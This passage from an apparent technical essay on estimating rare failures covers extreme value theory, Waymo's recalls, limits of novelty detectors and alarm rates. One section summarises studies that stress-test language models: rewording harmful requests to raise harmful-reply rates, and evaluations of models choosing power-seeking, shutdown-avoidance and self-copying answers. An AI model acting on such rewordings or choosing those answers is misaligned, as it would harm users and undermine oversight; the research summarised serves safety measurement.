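A sampler can also miss an entire type of crash. If the car crashes when the error is below −4.75 as well as above 4.75, the true rate doubles to about two in a million. A sampler centred at 4.75 lands below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ runs. The developer will therefore report half the true rate, again with a standard error of 10%. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because the rare run that did land at −4.75 would count as about 5 × 10¹⁴ crashes.

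Yang and colleagues' rule of drawing one test in ten from ordinary conditions rules out such enormous weights, but it would do little to help find the missing crash, which would turn up about once in 10 million runs. Sampling from two distributions, one on each side, solves the problem, but only if the developer already suspects that the other side is dangerous. Delecki and colleagues' diffusion sampler is meant to find such regions without being told where to look, but they could check that it worked only because plain simulation had already supplied the answer.

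### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory requires no model of the disturbances. The developer records how close each trip came to disaster and extrapolates from the worst trips to crashes. The usual method is called peaks over a threshold:

1. Choose a high threshold u and keep only the trips above it.
2. Calculate by how much each of these trips exceeds u, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses.
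3. Use the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of an excess larger than any on record.

The formula is

Pr(X > u + y) ≈ Pr(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s, according to which the excesses of most familiar distributions approach this form as the threshold rises.

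Suppose a developer records the hardest braking needed to avoid a collision on each of 10,000 trips. On 100 trips, it exceeded 4 metres per second squared, by an average of 0.5. The brakes can deliver at most 8, so the car crashes if the excess is above 4. The table shows the estimated crash rate for several values of ξ, with σ fixed at 0.5.

| Shape ξ | Estimated crash rate per trip |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
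| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 12,000 |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If the best estimate of ξ is zero, the data are compatible with every row, from crashes being impossible to one crash in 12,000 trips. A million trips would give about 10,000 excesses and cut the standard error to 0.01. The highest plausible crash rate would then be less than four times the lowest. A large fleet can collect that many trips in a few weeks.

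Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are worse versions of near misses, and more data can't fix that assumption where it is wrong. It is reasonable for late braking in dense traffic, which produces near misses of every degree. But a car that fails to detect a horse doesn't brake at all, so its log looks uneventful until the collision, and close calls with other cars provide no information about this failure, however many there are. Sornette makes this point about "dragon-kings", extreme events with causes of their own. Extrapolation also requires conditions to stay the same, as the rule of three does, and fifty hard stops in one storm provide much less information than fifty on different days.

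### Forecasting what a language model will do

Researchers can test such forecasts more easily on language models, because they can send a model the same query thousands of times and count the harmful replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of replies that show a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A company may test 1,000 queries and see no harmful reply, even though some of them would produce one in every 10,000 attempts. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast how often the worst query in a much larger set would produce a harmful reply.

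They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then assume that the highest scores have the kind of tail that the Pareto formula gives when ξ is zero. In that case the worst score among n queries rises in a straight line with ln n. The team fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

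In the main test, Jones and colleagues looked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

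The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. On average it was off by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and the factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably mattered little, since the average error was less than two percentage points. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

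The errors were much smaller in tests closer to ordinary use. When the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the harmful answer.

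These are good results for forecasts up to about a thousand times beyond the data. But the test queries and the later queries always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as people who want dangerous information will do by rewording their queries until something works.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, while its most effective rewording had a 28% chance. For Phi-4, the worst rewording of another request raised the chance from about 5 in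 a trillion to 0.15%.

To estimate such small numbers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, altering the model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often. Their estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, plain sampling used only 10,000 replies per request, too few to confirm a rate of 5 in a trillion. They also accurately forecast the worst case among "unseen" requests, but they had divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen request had close variants in the test set.

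### Checking estimates against known answers

Testing which methods work for events rarer than one in a million requires knowing the true rates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this with three very small language models. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish, and asked how often a particular rare token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction. They estimated the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. The rarest of the true rates are still imprecise, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

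Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally. The best extrapolation method splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treats these parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token. This can work even when nobody can find an input that produces it.

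For a true rate p and an estimate q, they scored the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The error score is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But many estimates were zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer facing an unknown risk would not know.

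Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate them. They proposed a method that approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the token, generates variations of them and sets a stricter requirement. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the final estimate, so thirty stages that each keep half the samples give a probability of about one in a billion.

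The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. The staged method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized far more, the older extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to activations that did not follow the distribution they had assumed. A sensor model with the wrong tail causes the same kind of error.

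*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that avoids assuming a distribution. The original model writes every word, while a program keeps a fixed number of unfinished replies, each with a weight. At intervals, the program groups the replies by how likely they look to end in the rare event. It copies replies in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate has the advantage of being unbiased whatever the grouping. But the estimate that missed half the crashes was also unbiased, and a grouping that separates the wrong replies can still leave a developer with no examples of an important failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

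*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares a simulation with what happened after release, whereas the tests above all compare one calculation with another. Before release, the new model continues a random sample of real conversations, and researchers measure how often it misbehaves. Where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the new rate better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4 cases, and better than assuming no change in 8 of 11. Where the rate changed less, the simulation was better in only 2 of 5 and 3 of 9 cases, respectively.

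This is some of the most direct evidence that simulation can predict real behaviour, and using real users' messages instead of invented ones strengthens it. But it mainly concerns misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 conversations shows only that the rate is below about one in 33,000. The recorded users were also replying to an earlier model, and might have written something else to the new one.

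### What a coverage score leaves out

A developer can report coverage, the share of a list of scenarios that the system has been through, instead of estimating a failure rate. Regulators can easily understand this score, and a low one is a useful warning. A high score is much harder to interpret because the people who wrote the list may have missed some scenarios. If nobody thought of a horse on the motorway, leaving it out of the tests doesn't lower the score. A simple count also treats a dropped mattress the same as a child behind a parked van, regardless of how often each occurs or how much harm could result.

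Coverage also depends on how broadly the list defines each scenario. One test with a lane closure is enough to cover "lane closure", but a car that passes it may still fail when the cones are further apart or a lorry hides the first sign. Dividing scenarios more finely soon produces more combinations than anyone can test. For example, 20 features with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

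Engineers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes about 200 well-chosen tests in this example. But any three features have 1,000 combinations of values, and 200 tests can include at most 200 of them. If a failure requires three particular values together, such as low sun, a wet road and a worker in white, the tests have at best a one-in-five chance of including that combination.

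There is a way to estimate what is missing without a complete list. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a fleet has logged N unusual encounters, and N₁ types appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type is about

N₁/N.

If 300 types of encounter each appeared once among 10,000 encounters, about 3% of future encounters will be of a new type. This estimate is more informative than a coverage score of 100%, but it depends on how narrowly the types are defined and on conditions staying the same. It also covers only encounters that the fleet noticed, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

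### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's recalls are the best public record of how a developer with an advanced simulator handles unusual situations on real roads. Most of these recalls are software updates, and the cars stay in service.

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The software could therefore classify a correctly stopped car as an obstruction and move it while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Austin's school district reported at least five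 more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

Waymo's example scenes for its World Model, presented in February 2026, included a flooded cul-de-sac. On 20 April an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded section of a real road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that NHTSA found the cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. Waymo restricted its cars' operation in bad weather the same day, and then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

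In April and May, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, and another seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco area. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars were failing to recognise the zones or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

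On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too.

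On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes, for which it had no remedy yet, and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which something had briefly hidden the officer from the car. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into the school-bus fix. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

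Waymo could therefore generate a flooded street more than two months before one of its cars failed to stop for a real one. Generating a scene doesn't show that the car will behave safely in it. The record doesn't show whether or how Waymo had tested its software on floods. It may not have run such a test, or the software may have passed a test in slow, deep water on a quiet street and then failed on a faster road.

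The failed fixes are stronger evidence than the flood. Waymo presumably considered its software ready when it returned to the freeways, but by November its cars were again driving into closed lanes. Its testing, whatever the mix of simulation and road driving, did not predict how the cars would perform.

More realistic images might not have helped in several of these cases, because the cars detected the water and stopped for the school buses but then did the wrong thing. To catch such errors in simulation, engineers need a correct definition of failure. If a test measures only the shortest time to collision, a car would still pass the test if it drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

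None of these situations was a black swan either. Driving lessons cover school buses and roadworks, and Waymo had clearly thought of floods. The recalls show that foreseeing an event does not ensure that a car handles it safely, which is discouraging for events nobody has foreseen.

### A good average with a poor record in rare situations

Waymo replies that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times used federal data to show that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself, but nothing in the recalls contradicts it.

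A simple calculation shows why. Suppose closed lanes account for one mile in 100,000, and set the human rate of injury crashes at 1, both there and elsewhere. A driverless car has a rate of 0.18 on ordinary miles, which is 82% lower, but is 100 times as dangerous as a person in closed lanes. Its overall rate is

0.18 × 0.99999 + 100 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.181.

The published improvement would fall only from 82% to 81.9%. The car would have to be about 82,000 times as dangerous as a human driver in closed lanes to cancel its advantage elsewhere. An average over all miles is therefore almost useless for judging the risk to road workers in closed lanes, though it is the right figure for judging whether the cars reduce injuries overall.

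Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they didn't raise the rate of injury crashes. The average also depends on where the cars have driven. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025 and paused that service for part of 2026, so most of its record probably comes from slower streets.

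Rare situations also come up more often as the fleet grows. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips occurs about every two weeks. If the cars fail at a constant rate in these situations, incidents will keep occurring steadily even while the average crash rate improves.

The DMV's order still allows the cars on surface streets and lets Waymo continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 300 lane closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than 1% of closures. That is feasible for a test fleet, provided the closures are not the same few roadworks visited repeatedly.

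## Can a detector recognise what nobody foresaw?

Engineers can send a test fleet through 300 lane closures because they know what a lane closure is and where to find one. They can't do the same for an event nobody has thought of. Developers can test an anomaly detector on surprises they have invented, but it is supposed to detect unforeseen events too.

### When detection can be learned

Part of the problem is mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), consider an algorithm that sees n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It must then sort a mixture in which an unknown share α is unfamiliar. If its rule wrongly rejects a share R_in of the familiar inputs and wrongly accepts a share R_out of the unfamiliar ones, its overall error is

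R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of training examples grows, for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if every possible combination is permitted.

The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones show the same dark shape at the roadside, and let α be the share of all images that are unfamiliar. If a detector makes no other mistakes, its error is 0.5α if it accepts the shape as familiar and 0.1 × (1 − α) if it rejects it. Accepting is better only if α is below one-sixth. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they can't show which rule to choose.

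Knowing α would not solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for the AUROC, a measure of ranking that does not depend on α. Different kinds of unfamiliar data can overlap with different familiar images, so the best ranking for one kind may be wrong for another.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions help. They distinguish cases where some finite number of examples is enough from cases where the developer can also determine that number in advance.

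| Assumption | Is a finite number of examples enough? | Can the developer fix the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs stay within a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No | No |
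| The same, with familiar inputs spread continuously over the region | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts an input only if no permitted possibility would make it unfamiliar. When there is a gap of τ, it accepts anything within τ of a familiar example and rejects the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more examples. This is close to the nearest-neighbour score, which Fang and colleagues also say can work when there is a gap.

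But the developer may need an enormous number of examples. Suppose n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each input, the gap τ is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any one number. If familiar inputs fill the whole space, the developer needs examples in about 10ⁿ small cells, or ten billion for n = 10. The developer also has to know τ, but can't learn from familiar data how close an unforeseen event will come to them. A detector built for a gap of 0.1 will accept an event at a distance of 0.05.

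Fang and colleagues also show that if the developer needs to cover only a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly the best both at accepting familiar data and at rejecting every permitted kind of unfamiliar data. If familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, ordinary neural networks can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

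These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a particular detector will miss a particular horse. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and warn that detection may be unlearnable for inputs close to familiar data, because some of them may overlap with it.

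### High probability for foreign images

A density-based detector can give unfamiliar images a high density, although it seems the most direct solution because such images should get a low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that can calculate an exact density for any image, on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They then gave it new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers, a kind of image that was not in its training data.

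The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The new photographs scored 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a density roughly 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind it had learned from. A detector that flagged low densities would have flagged the photographs of dogs and lorries instead of the house numbers.

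The same thing happened when the team trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and it also happened with two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect in a simplified version of Glow to the average and spread of the data and the curvature of the model's density. A simpler example, in which an "image" is 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, shows why spread matters. The image with the highest density is all zeros, but a random draw will practically never look like that. An image whose numbers vary half as much as usual has about 10⁵⁰⁰ times the density of a typical draw, though it is obviously different.

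This suggests also rejecting images whose density is too high to be typical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. Other researchers have blamed the design of particular models or small errors in the estimated density.

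Li and colleagues think the problem goes deeper. The probability that an image x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a density model supplies only the lower half. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred at 2. A perfect model of the familiar values flags those far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags the largest values and achieves 92.1%. A better description of normal conditions can therefore make a worse detector, and familiar data alone don't show in which direction the surprises lie.

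### A different question

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about detectors that use an image classifier. An unfamiliar image can have unusual features or lead to an uncertain prediction, but neither sign shows that the image comes from outside the training distribution.

One experiment shows the problem with features. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing.

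Larger networks learn more features, but detection still depends on using the relevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features for a given unfamiliar test set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one test set made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

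Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do. Even with features from their largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

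A classifier's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an input is unfamiliar. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all known classes, so a classifier is right to be unsure which label to give. When the team tested whether confidence-based scores could separate familiar photographs of this kind from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar objects, and the detectors did no better than chance on them.

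Ensembles measure uncertainty by how much their networks disagree. But as the networks train on more familiar images, they tend to agree more, even on unfamiliar ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a method that estimates this kind of uncertainty got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

This is a strong case against treating such scores as measurements of novelty. The scores are still useful because the best detectors recognise almost all clearly different images. But choosing a better threshold alone can't correct the errors, and a developer can't tell from familiar data which unfamiliar inputs will cause them.

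### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Even a perfect novelty detector would not determine whether an event matters. A giant inflatable gorilla outside a car dealership is unusual, but a car can drive past it. The Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break had ordinary vehicles in front of it, but the reason they were driving slowly made passing them dangerous. Hodge and colleagues say that detection must cover interactions between agents and the wider context as well as the distribution of the data. A monitor that scores one image at a time is unlikely to detect a traffic break.

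Even a correct alarm can be a nuisance. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants its software to keep working, not to reject every image. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks so that harmless changes don't affect the output. The better they succeed, the less a detector can learn about such changes from that output.

Language models seem well suited to judging what an event means, and some robot monitors already use them. But a model may recognise a danger and leave it out of its answer because nobody asked about it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested seven models for this. The idea comes from experiments on human attention, including one in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

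Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each case with each of three instructions: work up the nodule in detail, report the nodule and mention nothing else, or, in the third, open instruction, report all clinically significant findings. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

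The same four models also looked at chest images on which Shin had placed a yellow star. They either counted pairs of ribs or described everything they saw. The table shows how often each model left out the dangerous finding or the star.

| Model | Finding: detailed work-up | Finding: nodule only | Star: counting ribs | Star: open description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
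| GPT-4o | 92% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 100% | 46% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 50% | 21% |

With the open instruction, all four models reported nearly every dangerous finding in the text cases, so they could recognise these findings. Shin then tested three larger models on 24 of the cases and found that they were not reliably better. GPT-5 left out the finding in every valid answer to a narrow request, although only nine answers to the work-up request could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the instruction, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4% to 17%.

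The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios. When asked only about the vehicle ahead, the four original models failed to mention another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 3% to 42% of cases. Shin attributes the difference partly to the hazards being more obvious.

The work-up results matter most for safety. A model told to mention nothing else is following its instructions when it omits a collapsed lung, but someone who asks for a nodule work-up would presumably still want to hear about one. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When they read the full text in a repeat three weeks later, the two OpenAI models' omission rate was about 80%. All the cases came from a few templates, and no panel of doctors checked the judgments.

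The study suggests that a monitor needs to be asked an open question as well as a specific one. The vision-language model in Sentinel, for example, might correctly judge a robot's progress without mentioning that a child has come into the room, although nobody tested Sentinel for this.

In Shin's experiment, GPT-4o mini left the dangerous finding out of its report in all 24 cases that had one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original description for critical omissions and found all 24. It also raised three false alerts in 24 cases without a dangerous finding, or about 12%. With such small samples, the true miss rate could be as high as 12% and the true false-alert rate above 30%. The findings were standard medical emergencies that nobody had mentioned in the request, which are much easier to recognise than an event nobody has foreseen.

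### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A false-alert rate of 12% may be acceptable for a few dozen medical reports, but even 1% is far too high for a system that makes decisions all day. Suppose one decision in 100,000 involves a real anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal decisions. If π is the rate of real anomalies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

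π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f) = 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.00095.

In 100,000 decisions, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches 0.95 real anomalies on average, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If only one real anomaly in ten is dangerous, about one alarm in 10,500 signals a dangerous anomaly.

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making one such decision per second, would produce ten alarms a second. If a remote operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, the company must always have 300 operators on duty. Each operator would see a real anomaly about once every nine hours. Someone who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. If operators ignore half the alarms, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to less than 48%. Grouping repeated alarms about the same puddle would reduce the work considerably, but it would not reduce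 the share of incidents that turn out to be harmless.

The developer can raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more anomalies. The table assumes that scores for ordinary and anomalous cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give the rates in the first row.

| False alarms per 100,000 decisions | Real anomalies caught | Share of alarms that are real |
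|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 100 | 81% | 1 in 124 |
| 10 | 60% | 1 in 18 |
| 1 | 38% | 1 in 3.6 |

This imaginary detector's AUROC of 99.8% equals the best result on the easiest test set in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison. Yet at a threshold where about one alarm in four is real, it misses most anomalies. Conformal calibration can set the false-alarm rate but doesn't change this trade-off. The developer also doesn't know π for unforeseen events. If the true rate is one in a million, only about one in 10,500 alarms in the first row is real.

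An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. In the first row, a real anomaly is 95 times as likely after an alarm as before it. If ignoring a real anomaly causes 10,000 units of harm on average, and responding would prevent all of it, then responding to an alarm prevents about 9.5 units on average. That justifies slowing down briefly if doing so causes 1 unit of harm, but not an emergency stop that causes 100. A developer can therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses.

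### Ways to build a better detector

Supporters of detection have several answers to these problems, and the simplest is to combine signals. If two detectors each catch 95% of anomalies with 1% false alarms and their errors are independent, raising an alarm only when both flag an anomaly catches 90% of them. False alarms fall to 10 per 100,000 decisions, so about one alarm in 12 is real. This is much better than raising the threshold on one detector.

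But independence is hard to achieve. If a normal image that sets off one detector has a 30% chance of setting off the other, there are 300 false alarms per 100,000 decisions and only about one alarm in 330 is real. Li and colleagues tested methods that combine the Mahalanobis score or similar information with the classifier's outputs. The combinations helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on other unfamiliar images. Both signals come from the same network, so neither helps if the network represents a dog with the features of a cat. A camera and a radar would probably make less similar mistakes.

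Developers can also use outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of images outside its known classes. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most test sets of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A car trained this way might recognise more unfamiliar objects but drive worse in fog.

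Adding a class called "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

That result also suggests a risk in tuning a detector on near misses. If detectors generalise the way this network did, one tuned on deer and loose dogs may recognise a horse but miss a fallen power line. A log of near misses is still a better source of examples than a random collection of strange objects, because it contains real events that mattered. Dietterich proposed learning from near misses but reported no results, so the method's value for new kinds of event is still unclear.

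A detector can also monitor whether the system is failing at its task, whatever the cause. This avoids alarms about harmless novelties, and it worked well for Agia and colleagues' robots. But the definition of failure has to cover the new event. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane has a consistent plan and makes good progress, so a monitor that checks only those two things would raise no alarm.

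Researchers have tested most of these methods on unfamiliar examples that the model or detector had not seen before. Li and colleagues withheld whole classes of objects when they tested combined signals, outlier exposure and the extra class. Agia and colleagues tested their monitor on objects with new sizes and positions. But in each case the researchers chose the unfamiliar examples themselves, often from public collections that other researchers had already used to develop detectors, so the designers already knew of the events that were new to the model.

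In a stricter test, a separate team would collect the events and keep them secret until the designers had fixed the detector and its threshold. By the rule of three, the detector would have to catch all of about 60 such events to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of similar events. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of events that team had seen or could imagine.

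## Does the fallback work when it is needed?

No detector can reliably recognise every unforeseen event, so developers want a fallback behaviour, such as stopping, that is safe whatever has gone wrong. Two incidents in San Francisco tested this idea. In 2023 a driverless car moved off after a crash without waiting for human advice and injured someone. In 2025 many driverless cars blocked ambulances and fire engines while waiting for human advice.

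### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. The fullest account of what followed is the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied the technical analysis.

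When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction. On the far side, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
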